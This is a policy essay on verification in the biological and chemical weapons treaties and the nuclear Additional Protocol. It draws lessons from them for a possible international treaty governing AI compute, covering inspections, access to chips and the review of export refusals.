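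The talks on a biological protocol fit this account. The protocol would have created a permanent organisation, and most of the recorded disputes were about terms, such as who could start an investigation and who could review a refused export. India and Iran lost little by waiting, since the ban stayed in force. The original BWC fits too. Fearon expects states to bargain little or settle for vague commitments when they see no way to enforce a deal, and negotiators took less than three years to turn a British draft into the 1972 treaty, which had no inspectors.

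The American rejection in 2001 fits Fearon's argument about bargaining less well, because the United States said that no redrafting would help, so it was not holding out for better terms. Its main objection was that inspectors wouldn't catch violators, which is a problem of enforcement. Fearon would expect a government with that doubt to avoid serious talks, and to some extent the United States did, since its agencies spent years arguing about what they wanted. He also accepts that domestic politics and technical complexity can delay an agreement.

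His result about delay also depends on there being only two possible deals. He acknowledges that bargaining theory gives no clear answer when states can split the difference, and the 55 governments in Geneva had many ways to do so. The CWC was also meant to last indefinitely, but its negotiators still finished, perhaps partly because Iraq's chemical attacks in the 1980s had made it more dangerous to have no treaty. The model suggests that states would argue less over a five-year trial of inspections than over a permanent system, although they would have to bargain again when the trial ended.

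### Wide compliance and shallow commitments

States keep most of their treaty promises, even though other states seldom punish violations. Some scholars concluded that enforcement matters little and that most violations come from unclear rules or weak administrations. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) suspected that states mostly promise what they would have done anyway. They compared this to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes because it plays easy pieces.

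They call a treaty deep if it requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. The deeper the treaty, the more a state can gain by cheating, so the stronger the punishment has to be. In their model of a trade agreement, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. The threat of two periods of retaliation can support a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The figures depend on the payoffs they assumed.

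One of their examples of shallowness is the nuclear arms talks of the 1970s. The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty was easy to comply with because it allowed the two superpowers to increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent, which was close to what they already planned.

Compliance with limits on oil pollution from ships improved after governments strengthened both monitoring and punishment. From 1954 to 1978, tankers discharged between three and thirty times the legal limit, and nobody could easily catch them at sea. Governments then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which officials can see in port, and allowed ports to detain ships without the right certificate. One day's detention cost an operator about $20,000, and compliance became almost perfect.

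The BWC's membership of 189 states is less impressive by this standard. For most of them, the ban is shallow because they had never planned to make biological weapons. It was fairly shallow even for the United States, which had renounced its own programme in 1969. It was deep for the Soviet Union, which would have had to end a large secret programme to comply, and broke the ban instead. A high overall compliance rate would therefore be weak evidence that the ban restrained the few states that wanted such weapons.

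Downs and colleagues suggest that a group might get a deeper agreement by leaving out states that would often break it, though they say they don't know whether states have to choose between depth and wide membership. The CWC doesn't fit this idea well, since nearly every state joined and the strongest had to destroy their stockpiles. But it was deep mainly for the eight countries that had declared weapons to destroy.

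A small, strict group also works better for trade than for weapons. Countries that lower tariffs among themselves gain even if other countries keep theirs. If only trustworthy states accept biological inspections, they pay for the inspectors and still don't know what the others are doing. Supporters of the 2001 protocol saw this problem when they decided not to continue without the United States.

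### Inspections that expose the inspected state

A government that has no intention of cheating may still refuse inspectors, because other states could use what they learn to attack or overthrow it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement has to reveal enough for other states to detect cheating, but not so much that it puts the inspected government in danger. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

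In their model, one state could arm in secret while another watches it. If the first state is caught, it loses its reward for staying unarmed. It also loses the reward if it succeeds in arming, because success becomes known. If p is the chance of success in a given period and d is the chance of detection, the chance of losing the reward is p + d(1 − p).

As an illustration, suppose the reward is worth 10, the expected gain from cheating is 5, and p is 10 per cent. With spies and satellites alone, d might be 20 per cent. The chance of losing the reward is then 28 per cent and the expected loss is 2.8, so the state cheats. If inspectors raise d to 80 per cent and nothing else changes, the expected loss is 8.2 and the state complies.

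However, inspectors usually also learn where the air defences are or how weak the army is. Suppose the deal is worth 3 more to the watching state than an attack, and the inspectors' information makes an attack worth 4 more than before. The watching state now does better by attacking. The state that would host the inspectors can foresee this, so it keeps them out.

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. They argue that Iraq had nothing left to hide by then. The inspections were therefore never thorough enough to convince the world that Iraq had given up its weapons programmes, which contributed to the 2003 war. During the Cold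 War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could count without inspections, and they agreed to inspections only in the rare cases where both thought the risk was mild.

The evidence from between the world wars is less clear. Coe and Vaynman say that limits on large warships worked because spies could check them reliably. Downs and colleagues cite the same naval treaty as an example of repeated violations. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons each, over the 33,000-ton limit, and the United States failed to detect most of Japan's breaches. Spies could probably count battleships well enough, but they could not measure the ships' weight. Limits that outsiders can check without entering the country avoid the security problem, but some violations will go unnoticed.

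In a recent case, Israel and the United States attacked several of Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, according to a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency, IAEA (2026). Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Almost a year later, inspectors still could not verify its declared stocks of enriched uranium, according to the Washington Examiner's *IAEA’s inability to enter Iran blocks oversight of nuclear program* (2026). No public evidence shows that anything inspectors had learned guided the strikes, and foreign intelligence services had been watching the main sites for years. But a government could refuse inspectors just because it suspects that its declarations might one day help somebody choose targets.

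The same trade-off explains the American position on biological weapons verification better than Fearon's model does. The United States thought that any visit thorough enough to find a weapons programme would also expose American biodefence work. Managed access eases this trade-off in chemistry but helps less in biology, where covering the equipment may also hide the evidence.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes a similar dilemma for dual-use technology in general. Commercial secrets make this dilemma worse. Coe and Vaynman's model is about military power, so it leaves out drug companies that worry about their competitors, although such companies strongly influenced the American decision.

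The trade-off can become more or less severe when the government changes. In a later book, summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that uncertainty after a change of leaders or during unrest can make agreements between adversaries possible. Syria opened up to chemical weapons inspectors after Assad fell, which partly supports her argument, although the new government was keeping an old promise rather than making a new agreement.

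### Consensus, linkage and what the law requires

Negotiators often decide by consensus, which gives every participant a veto over the whole text. If each of 55 governments independently had a 95 per cent chance of accepting a draft, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only about 6 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it would be about 58 per cent. Real governments negotiate in groups and influence one another, so this calculation exaggerates the difficulty, but it shows how a text with very broad support can still fail.

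A veto is most useful to a government that wants concessions on exports, money or sanctions, because it can refuse inspections until it gets them. Diplomats call this linkage, and it can help everyone. Suppose inspections benefit exporting countries by 5 and harm importing countries by 2, while help for laboratories benefits importers by 4 and harms exporters by 1. Neither proposal would pass alone, since each leaves one side worse off. If both pass together, exporters gain 4 and importers gain 2.

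The importers might also demand an end to the Australia Group, which would be worth 3 to them but leave the exporters 6 worse off. The exporters would then be 2 worse off overall than with no agreement, so they would refuse the whole deal, and the importers would lose the help for laboratories too. Linkage works as long as each side gains more than it loses from the combined demands.

The biological talks have involved both kinds of linkage. In the 1990s, Iran demanded more in a settlement on exports than suppliers would give, while the Working Group's paired mechanisms for cooperation and scientific advice are a more modest exchange. Rich countries use linkage too, as the Dutch threat over the cooperation fund showed.

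The BWC itself doesn't require consensus for an amendment. Any party may propose one, and once a majority of parties (currently 95 of 189) have accepted it, it binds those parties. Each remaining party is bound only if it accepts the amendment later. Iran therefore can't legally stop Brazil, Germany and 93 other parties from adding inspections that apply only to themselves.

The CWC's amendment rule is stricter. A single party can block an amendment by voting against it at the conference called to consider it. In the BWC, a state's veto comes only from the way the parties choose to run their meetings.

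States have reasons to keep deciding by consensus. Small states fear that a majority would ignore them. Large states can avoid being outvoted on security, and China already complains about votes in the OPCW. Supporters of verification most want inspections in the states that would vote no, and a vote can't produce those. A holdout's power therefore depends on how much the other states need it. If Fiji refused biological inspections, the rest could go ahead with little loss, but few would want to go ahead without the United States or China.

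States have sometimes changed the rules so that a single objector can no longer block a decision. Before the World Trade Organization was created, either side in a trade dispute could block the adoption of a ruling. Now a ruling takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it. Downs and colleagues think members would not have accepted the deeper trade commitments made at that time without stronger enforcement.

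Bypassing a country's veto at one stage does not help if that country can block the treaty at the next. Supporters of the nuclear test ban treaty got round India's objection in 1996, but the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries, including India, have ratified it. Thirty years later it is still not in force.

### Promises of access that nobody can enforce

Suppose negotiators agree to exchange inspections for technology. An importing country accepts inspectors now, and suppliers promise to sell it equipment later. Once the inspectors are in place, the suppliers have less reason to keep their promise. A careful government will consider that risk before it signs.

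A simple model makes the question more exact. A state joins if

qA + L > C

where A is the value of the promised access, q is the chance that suppliers deliver it, L is what the state would lose by staying out, and C is the cost of inspection. Dividing by A shows that q has to be greater than (C − L)/A. All the numbers here are illustrative.

| Situation | A | L | C | q must be above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
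| Staying out costs nothing | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Staying out costs some trade | 10 | 3 | 4 | 0.1 |
| A rival supplier replaces most of that trade | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0.3 |
| The rival also offers half of the promised access | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.6 |

If a state loses nothing by staying out, it will join only if it believes suppliers are at least 40 per cent likely to deliver. If outsiders lose trade worth 3, a 10 per cent chance is enough. A treaty can thus attract members with a promise few of them trust, as long as outsiders lose enough. If L is greater than C, the state joins without any promise.

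A rival supplier weakens that pressure. Suppose a vaccine maker in a country outside the treaty can no longer buy German fermenters but can get similar ones from China, which does not belong to the Australia Group. The country's loss from staying out falls from 3 to 1, and q now has to be above 0.3. The rival may also lower A, because access through the treaty is worth less to a country that can get half of it elsewhere without inspections. If so, the promise has to be more likely than not to be kept. Members could respond by making the promise firmer, offering more, asking for less intrusive inspections or bringing the rival into the treaty.

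Iran's membership of the CWC shows why L matters. Iran ratified when q was low, but staying out would have restricted its trade in chemicals. The model also leaves out what a state gains when inspectors check its neighbours, which probably mattered most to Iran. This gain could be added as another term on the left-hand side.

A BWC party that refuses new inspections has an L close to zero, because it is already a member, other parties do not cut off its trade, and its neighbours remain bound by the ban. Refusing may look suspicious, but other parties will refuse too. If the model is right, adding inspections to the BWC would therefore require a more believable promise of access than the CWC needed. Letting others review suppliers' export decisions would have made the promise more believable, but suppliers have refused this since 2001.

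Dividing the exchange into stages can reduce the need for trust. If a state first accepts a quarter of the inspections in return for a quarter of the access, it risks only a quarter as much before it finds out whether suppliers keep their word. Suppliers are also protected, because they have not given full access to a government that might then refuse inspections. But this only works if the state can stop after the first stage without being treated as a violator.

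### The nuclear Additional Protocol

Nuclear inspections became stronger without an amendment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The NPT requires states without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, under which inspectors check the nuclear material those states declare. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting, which showed that checking declared material was not enough.

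Amending the NPT would have been extremely difficult, because an amendment needs approval from a majority of parties, including all five recognised nuclear powers and every party on the IAEA's board. The agency took the measures that its existing agreements allowed, such as environmental sampling at declared sites. For measures that those agreements didn't allow, its board approved a model for a new, optional agreement in 1997. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) describes this agreement as a legal document that the IAEA negotiates with each state separately. The agreement gives inspectors more information and access to more places, so that they can look for undeclared activities as well as check declared ones.

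The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) lists 143 states with a protocol in force at the end of that year. The European Union's diplomatic service, EEAS (2026), reports that Saint Vincent and the Grenadines followed in 2025 and Guinea and Somalia in 2026, which brings the total to 146. These include the five recognised nuclear powers and India, whose agreements cover much less. The other 140 have both a full safeguards agreement and a protocol, according to the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna's *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント* (June 2026). The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* reports that another 47 states without nuclear weapons had a safeguards agreement but no protocol at the end of 2024.

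Many developing states have joined, including Ghana, Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa, Mexico, Cuba and Vietnam. This is good evidence that they don't oppose intrusive inspection as such. But joining took a long time. Thailand signed in 2005 and brought its protocol into force in 2017. Malaysia and Tunisia also signed in 2005 but had not brought theirs into force by the end of 2024. Inspectors then need years to examine a country. According to the EU statement, the IAEA has reached its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use for 75 states, and is still working on another 63.

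Suppliers gave buyers a reason to accept the protocol. Australia requires it before selling uranium to a country without nuclear weapons. The UAE accepted it as part of the deal that let it buy American nuclear technology, signing in 2009 and bringing it into force in 2010. In the joining model, such rules raise both A and L, and q is high because a reactor contract is much firmer than a general promise to cooperate.

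Brazil, Argentina and Egypt have not joined, for different reasons. Brazil objects to turning a voluntary measure into the standard for everyone, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a project that tracks nuclear disarmament. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy said it would accept no further restrictions until the nuclear powers had made progress on disarming. The country also has secrets to protect, since it enriches uranium with centrifuges of its own design, which it has shielded from inspectors' view, and is building a nuclear-powered submarine. Because it has its own uranium and can enrich some of it, foreign suppliers have less power to pressure it into joining.

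Argentina has objected less on principle. It and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear sites through a joint agency since the early 1990s, and both argue that this already gives the world extra assurance. If Argentina signed the protocol alone, it would put pressure on Brazil and might upset an arrangement that ended a long rivalry. Both countries belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus. When the group made the protocol a condition for sales of enrichment technology in 2011, it accepted a regional arrangement like theirs as a temporary substitute.

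Egypt has stayed out of the protocol because of Israel, which is widely believed to have nuclear weapons and has never joined the NPT. Egyptian governments have said for years that they will not take on further obligations while Israel accepts none. In September 2026 the IAEA's general conference voted 112 to none for Egypt's annual resolution calling for safeguards on every nuclear facility in the Middle East, according to the Egyptian news site Elbalad. These resolutions have not changed either country's position.

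South Africa accepts the inspections even though it shares Brazil's view of the law. It has had a protocol since 2002 and wants every state to have one, but agrees that each should be free to decide whether to adopt it. An optional protocol allows for that position, but its weakness is that a state can also decide to stop applying it. Iran signed its protocol in 2003 and never ratified it. It applied the protocol provisionally from January 2016 under its nuclear deal with the major powers, then stopped in February 2021, when inspectors most needed the access.

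### Amendment, optional protocol or separate treaty

States that want biological inspections could follow any of three routes, and none would bind a country that refuses.

| Route | When it takes effect | Who can hold it up | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the BWC | When 95 parties have accepted it | No single state by law, but anyone if a consensus meeting drafts it | None for verification |
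| Optional protocol | When its own conditions are met, or state by state | Any participant, if the drafters work by consensus | The nuclear Additional Protocol |
| Separate treaty | When its own conditions are met | Nobody, if supporters leave the consensus forum and name no essential members | The Arms Trade Treaty |

An amendment would put the verification rules in the same treaty as the ban and give them the same standing. But it would need 95 acceptances, which could delay the first inspection by many years, and until every party had accepted, some would be under the old treaty and others under the new one. The parties have also been reluctant to reopen the text. In 1996 Iran proposed adding an explicit ban on use, but the parties did not adopt it, partly because they feared casting doubt on what the treaty already prohibited.

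The 2001 draft protocol was also optional, since it would have bound only the states that ratified it. The main difference from the nuclear protocol was that it needed a new inspectorate. The IAEA already had inspectors, a budget and an agreement with almost every country, so one state could accept stronger inspections without waiting for any other. The BWC has a staff of four. Somebody would have to create and pay for an inspectorate before the first state could join, so the 2001 draft needed 65 ratifications to take effect. A few governments could start smaller by paying for a team that visits only volunteers, but they would learn nothing about the states they worry about.

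A separate treaty gives supporters the most freedom. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate sales of conventional weapons. Within a week, its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. The treaty entered into force the next year. *Status of Participation* (Solmirano, 2026) lists 118 parties as of August 2026, along with 25 states that had signed without joining and 52 that had done neither. Asia has a quarter of the world's states but only 9 per cent of the parties. The United States and Russia, two of the largest arms exporters, are not parties.

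Leaving the BWC would also put developing states at a disadvantage because Article X is part of that treaty, and a new one would contain only the promises of cooperation that its drafters chose to include. Importing countries would have to negotiate for those promises again, with suppliers that could now threaten to go ahead without them. An optional protocol keeps the link to Article X and lets willing states begin, so it is probably the most practical of the three options for biology. Its supporters would still have to find the money for inspectors and make joining worth more than staying out.

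## Which lessons apply to compute, and what terms they suggest

No compute treaty exists yet, so negotiators could put inspections, access to technology and trade rules into the first text, as the drafters of the CWC did, rather than having to add inspectors to an existing ban. How well those terms would work depends partly on whether compute is more like chemistry or biology.

### Biology, chemistry and compute compared

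| | Biology | Chemistry | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of facilities | Low: a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant | Medium: inspectors can list the relevant plants | High for large data centres, low for a few hundred chips |
| Number of suppliers | Many | Many | Very few for advanced chips |
| What the rule turns on | Intent | Intent, with tonnages that trigger inspection | Quantity of operations or chips |
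| Commercial secrets at risk | Production methods and plant layouts | Recipes, which inspectors rarely need to see | Code, training data and finished models |
| How fast technology outgrows the rule | Slowly for the ban, quickly for any list of microbes | Slowly | Very quickly |

Compute has an advantage in the first three rows, and the third probably matters most. An inspector in a vaccine plant has to judge what the staff intend to do with a tank of bacteria, whereas an inspector in a data centre can learn a good deal by counting chips. Even at the full rated speed of their fastest common number format, 500 H100 chips perform about 8.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, so an inspector who counts 500 chips can rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP there in that time.

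The last two rows show ways in which chemicals are easier to inspect than compute. To find out what a large cluster computed, an inspector may have to see code and data. These are among an AI company's most valuable assets, and a thief can copy them.

Vaynman and Volpe compare technologies more systematically, by how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more if the uses look alike, and they also learn more about unrelated things if the technology is widely used. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of these problems a "dead zone" for arms control and test the idea on 24 weapons technologies.

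Nuclear technology has only the first problem. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but nuclear sites are fairly isolated from the rest of a country's industry and military. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal civilian nuclear secrets for the Soviet Union, but mentioned no risk to the country's other defences. Space technology developed both problems in the 1970s. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and by then armies and companies used satellites for many purposes they depended on. Three rounds of American and Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

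Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI face "insurmountable challenges". They expect the signs of military use to lie deep in the software, and expect states to refuse to reveal that software because it will also run many other systems. This is a good argument against a treaty that bans military AI, but a weaker one against a compute threshold, which applies to any very large training run, regardless of who orders it. They also excluded components such as microprocessors from their data, although they say most of the technologies they excluded would have scored badly on both questions.

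Their scheme also doesn't fit the two weapons treaties well. They score modern biology and chemistry the same. In both, peaceful and military work look alike, armies make little use of the weapons, and industry widely uses the underlying technology. Yet they put biology in the dead zone and chemistry in a group where intrusive inspection is possible, so something else must explain why only one of the treaties has inspectors. The CWC's lists of chemicals and tonnages are probably part of the explanation, and a compute threshold would work similarly.

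Their history of rockets suggests another way to make violations easier to recognise. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, largely because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch pads. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets were at well-known launch centres, so the United States could stop demanding inspections. The MIRI draft would deliberately create a similar separation by moving clusters into declared facilities. A large cluster anywhere else would be a violation, regardless of what it was computing.

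Inspectors would still have to check the declared chips, which might serve a bank, a hospital and a defence ministry at the same time. For technologies that are easy to recognise but widely used, Vaynman and Volpe find that states usually rely on their own intelligence or restrict where and when inspectors can go. States are therefore more likely to accept a compute rule that inspectors can check mostly by counting chips and measuring power than one that requires them to read code.

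### How long the advantage would last

Some of the tools for checking compute already work when developers aren't trying to evade them. Ansari reports that, in tests on ten kinds of model, software recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from a cluster's power use, network traffic and similar signals. But nobody has systematically tested the software against a developer who disguises the work. H100 chips also contain counters that track their operations, but engineers designed these for finding faults, so an owner could probably tamper with them.

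Better algorithms are a more basic problem. Adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used for its original training. A developer could also train a large model with permission, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller one that stays below the threshold. Many recent models improve their answers by computing for longer after a user asks a question, which a limit on training does not count. One critic whom Ansari cites argues that cheap open models with strong reasoning have already made the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP obsolete.

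Training across several sites is also becoming easier to hide. In one such project, the sites exchanged updates only about every 38 minutes, so a regulator watching network traffic would have seen little. The analysts Ansari cites disagree about China as a new chip supplier. One says it is generations behind in key equipment, while another says Chinese chips are close to matching recent Western designs.

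These trends cause different problems. Scattered training and new suppliers make the chips harder to find. Better algorithms leave the chips as easy to count as before, but the threshold no longer covers the systems that originally worried governments. Inspectors could then confirm full compliance even as developers train those systems.

Ansari cites an estimate that if engineers began developing tamper-resistant meters at the start of 2027, the meters would be in wide use between mid-2032 and early 2035. By then the suppliers' control of chip manufacturing may already have weakened, so treaty members who waited for the best tools might no longer be able to make every manufacturer install them.

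### Access to compute in return for inspections

Developing states have asked for technology in every weapons negotiation, and several writers now propose offering it in AI agreements. An early example is *Chips for Peace*, by O'Keefe (2024), an American legal researcher who had worked at OpenAI. *Chips for Peace*, named after President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, proposed that member states regulate their most capable AI systems, share the benefits and keep dangerous systems from non-members. The countries that gained most from AI would pay for the benefit-sharing programme. Recipients would help design it and could choose among cheap use of existing models, help adapting them, reserved computing capacity, training for officials and cash.

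In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, written for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, Stauffacher (2026) makes access to AI a condition of agreement. He proposes binding rules only for systems that both take 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP to train and show exceptional capabilities. He expects most governments to refuse even these rules if the leading countries seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". To provide access, he proposes measures including regional computing centres, money to adapt open models to local languages and laws, and public funding for models that anyone may use, such as Switzerland's Apertus.

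The MIRI draft would let members use the coalition's computing clusters for "socially beneficial AI applications". This is a narrower offer, because someone other than the user would decide what was beneficial and supervise the work.

The weapons treaties provide much more support for offering a specific exchange than for making a general promise. States have argued for decades about what suppliers owe under Article X of the BWC, whereas the United Arab Emirates accepted stronger nuclear inspections as part of a deal for reactor technology. Stauffacher draws a similar lesson from the NPT. Many developing states think the nuclear powers never properly kept their promise to share peaceful technology, so he wants access to compute to be "real, funded, and early".

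Compute is easier to lend than laboratory equipment, because a cloud company can close an account in minutes, while a supplier can't easily take back a fermenter. Lending compute would reduce a risk that O'Keefe worries about, that a member might leave the agreement and keep the chips and models. But it would also make the importer less secure, because the owner could cut off the service during an unrelated dispute. The importer would also depend on distant data centres that could be attacked. Stauffacher describes attacks on data centres in the Gulf in 2026 that disrupted banks and transport in neighbouring countries that were not fighting.

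A regional computing centre under shared ownership would be a reasonable compromise. If Ghana, Senegal and several neighbours owned one together, inspectors could visit a single site, no member could leave with all the chips, and no foreign company could close the centre on its own. The owners would still depend on foreign suppliers for repairs and replacements.

Giving a hundred countries 290 H100s each would cost about 900 million US dollars at the prices used earlier, or about 9 million per country. The total is roughly the price of the chips for one training run of 10^26 FLOP. If the chips lasted four years, the average cost would be about 225 million dollars a year. Stauffacher points out that many of these countries also lack reliable power, fast connections and engineers, and that donated hardware is useless without them, so the full cost would be much larger.

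He would raise the money through development banks and the International Development Association, the World Bank's fund for poor countries. But that fund also supports clinics and electricity, so donors could relabel existing aid. O'Keefe would require contributions from those who benefit most, but he admits that arms control bodies are often short of money. The OPCW struggles because its members pay late, and the proposed BWC cooperation fund has already gone from compulsory to voluntary payments. A small charge on sales of AI chips would provide steadier funding, and a treaty body that tracked the chips would already know how many each company had sold.

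Because no international court is likely to force the United States to ship chips, the treaty could tie inspections to delivery. Ghana's duty to admit inspectors might begin when the regional centre opens, and lapse if the centre goes a year without the promised capacity. In the joining model, this would raise the chance that suppliers deliver and reduce what Ghana loses if they don't. But a supplier that secretly wanted to end inspections could do so by stopping its payments.

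American strategy is a more serious obstacle than cost. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank in Washington, recommended that the United States keep ranking countries in tiers and use chips as leverage in deals with "geopolitical swing states". A guarantee for every member would remove much of that leverage. Washington would accept it only in return for something that separate deals can't provide, most obviously inspections in China. American companies might also gain. Baker and colleagues suggest that checks on how buyers use exported chips could replace bans on whole countries, which would let chip makers sell more.

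### Trade limits on states outside the treaty

The CWC penalised states that stayed out by cutting them off from some chemicals. O'Keefe's whole plan depends on a similar power to cut states off from chips and data centres, and members that broke the rules could also lose access. The MIRI team's proposal goes further. It would ban imports of AI services from non-members and restrict the raw materials that non-members need for the AI supply chain.

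Such limits should affect compute more than they affected chemistry, because a data centre outside a coalition of the United States, China and their main suppliers would have almost nowhere else to buy chips.

Many developing states would see this as an export control under another name, and they would be partly right. O'Keefe accepts that his arrangement might at first resemble COCOM, the committee through which Western countries restricted sales to the communist bloc during the Cold War. If the restrictions came before the benefits, importers would be back where they were after 1992, when the Australia Group promised to review its controls and then kept them. The MIRI team is also unlikely to reassure anyone by citing the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as examples of how to treat states that pursue forbidden technology.

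The CWC's limits were easier to accept because governments had several years to join before the full ban on Schedule 2 trade began, and because a state could escape the limits by joining. A compute treaty would need to keep that second option open. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies should be members. If only democracies could join, other governments would face penalties for staying out of an agreement they weren't allowed to enter. Any state that accepts the inspections should be able to join without a vote, unlike applicants to the Australia Group.

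The CWC's trade limits also put pressure on the United States to ratify, but that pressure would be hard to repeat with chips. If the United States refused to join a compute agreement, members could hardly stop buying from Nvidia without hurting themselves more than the United States. Limits on the chip trade would therefore be fair only if the leading suppliers had already joined and accepted the same duties.

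### The same inspections for the leading AI states

India gave up its chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which applies the same rules to every member, but it still refuses to join the NPT, which has different rules for nuclear and non-nuclear states. NPT inspections fall mainly on states without nuclear weapons. A compute treaty with a high threshold could reverse this pattern, because most of its inspections would take place in the United States and China. Stauffacher wants the duties to depend on what a system can do, so that they apply identically to American, Chinese, European and open models. He thinks this would also make them easier for rivals to negotiate.

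His model is bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments agreed on shared standards for the few banks whose failure could endanger the global system and left the rest to national rules. Compute rules with a similarly narrow scope would suit Ghana, whose companies would mostly be exempt. But each government still supervises its own banks, so the example gives little reason to think that the United States or China would admit foreign inspectors.

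The leading states also have the most to hide. O'Keefe notes that governments may find it harder to regulate their own AI development than that of private companies. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the information needed to verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons could create "an unacceptable risk". The United States raised a similar objection to biological inspections in 2001. Military AI work would give both it and China another strong reason to refuse compute verification.

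Exempting military data centres would remove that objection, but a government could then carry out a forbidden training run in one. Managed access is a better model. Every state could cover screens and keep inspectors away from code at a sensitive site, as long as the inspectors could count the chips, check the seals and measure the power. They would learn less than in a commercial data centre, but the American army and the Ghanaian army would have the same rights.

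Equality also depends on who can stop an inspection. Under the CWC, this takes a large majority of the council, which is far more equal than the vetoes in the MIRI draft. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) would let a council under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations set the rules for chip exports. The choice would matter a great deal to developing states, since none belong to the G7 and only a few to the OECD.

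The CWC's voting rule, which gives no state a veto, might keep the leading states from joining. If either the United States or China insisted on a veto, the other members would have to accept an unequal treaty or go without a country whose chips they most want to inspect.

### Reasons and review when a supplier refuses chips

In the 1990s, India, Iran and others demanded binding review of refusals to export biological equipment, but suppliers rejected the demand. Recent compute proposals focus more on helping suppliers. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that participating governments share information about the licences they deny, as suppliers of military and dual-use goods already do under the Wassenaar Arrangement. A company refused chips in one country might then have trouble buying them anywhere, without learning why. The access plans of Stauffacher and the MIRI team include no appeal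 for such a buyer.

Refusals to export chips may be easier to review fairly than refusals to export biological equipment. Suppose the US Commerce Department refused to let the hypothetical Ghanaian company import its 20,000 chips because officials suspected they would end up in China. Under a compute treaty, some of the evidence would come from inspections. A panel could check whether the company still had the chips it had bought before, whether their reported locations matched its declaration, and whether it had admitted inspectors. The panel could often do this without seeing secret intelligence, the main difficulty in the case of the German fermenter for Pakistan. A company with no inspection record could start with a smaller shipment.

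Suppliers would refuse some requests for reasons unrelated to diversion. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, advised the US government to keep building data centres with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, under safeguards to ensure that these countries "do not overtake the United States' lead in AI compute". A Saudi company could pass every inspection and still be refused because of that limit. If suppliers had to give written reasons, they would find it harder to present commercial or strategic rivalry as a security concern, though officials could still use vague wording.

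A compromise would leave the final decision with the supplier but make it pay for an unjustified refusal. The supplier would have to give its reasons within, say, 30 days, and consult the buyer's government. If they still disagreed, a panel would publish an opinion. If the panel sided with the buyer and the supplier still refused, the buyer's country could claim equivalent time at a shared computing centre, at the supplier's expense.

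Suppliers would object that outsiders were putting a price on their security judgements. In 2001 the European Union objected even to consultations. Importers might think the procedure too weak, because a rich government could pay and keep refusing. The procedure would still give Ghana more than the BWC, the CWC or the current American licensing system does.

### Verification from the start

The BWC's parties have spent more than thirty years trying to add inspections to a ban already in force. The lesson is to agree on verification first, which is difficult for compute because some of the best verification tools do not exist yet.

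The MIRI team recommends a gradual start, with openness and confidence-building while engineers develop ways to verify the rules. Ansari proposes domestic regulation first, then bilateral enforcement, and finally a multilateral treaty. He says this follows the history of nuclear arms control, but the multilateral NPT opened for signature in 1968, four years before the first bilateral American and Soviet limits on long-range missiles. His order also has a political drawback, because the United States and China would have settled many of the rules between them by the time most developing states joined.

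A first treaty could require declarations, visits and interviews from the start, since these need little new technology, and add meters later if tests showed that the meters worked. Its compute threshold would have to be high enough for these simpler checks to be useful.

Negotiators would still have to decide how later tools become compulsory. If every member had to agree each time, a single government could block them, as under the BWC. If a technical body could add them without a vote, Ghana might agree to visits and later be required to accept remote shutdown switches. The CWC's members are still arguing about their majority vote to let the OPCW name those responsible for chemical attacks. It would be safer to put the inspectors' powers and the host's rights in the treaty itself, and let a large majority change only the tools.

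Access to compute needs the same treatment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* covers how to locate chips, confirm that known chips aren't doing a large training run, and authenticate tests of AI models. It explicitly leaves out benefit-sharing and enforcement. That limit is sensible for technical research, but a treaty drafted the same way would have exact rules for inspectors and only a vague paragraph about cooperation. The BWC, by contrast, promises cooperation but has no inspectors.

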